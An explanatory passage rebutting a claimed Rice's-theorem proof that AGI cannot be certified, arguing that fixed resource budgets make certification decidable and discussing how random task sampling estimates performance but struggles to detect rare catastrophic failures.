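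Any program has slower versions that give the same outputs, since a programmer can always add pointless loops. A property that includes a time limit therefore can't depend on outputs alone, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Fox doesn't conclude from this that a test for intelligence exists. Some properties outside the theorem are also undecidable, and the question remains open without a precise definition of intelligence.

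In January 2026 Majumdar offered a precise definition of AGI and claimed to prove that no program can correctly certify, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. The definition fixes the mix of tasks and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The proof applies Rice's theorem, but the budget undermines that step. The usual reduction would build an agent that runs some program P before doing anything useful, so that it qualifies as an AGI only if P stops. But if the budget allows a trillion steps, the agent qualifies only if P stops within a trillion steps, and anyone can check whether it does by running P for that long.

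With a finite list of tasks and a fixed budget, a certifier could in principle run the agent on every task and calculate its score. If there are too many tasks to run, about 18,400 drawn at random from the specified mix are enough to estimate the agent's success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The sample can't settle cases almost exactly on the borderline, but few decisions should depend on them.

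Majumdar also concludes that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are "ill-posed" if they require the AI to certify that it, or its successor, is an AGI. Even if the theorem held, it would rule out only a certifier that was right about every agent. Self-improvement also doesn't need a certificate, because an AI could compare each new version with the old one on a sample of tasks and keep whichever did better, much as developers do now.

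Sampling is far less useful for ruling out rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic in one task out of a billion, it takes about three billion random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which the system is later used.
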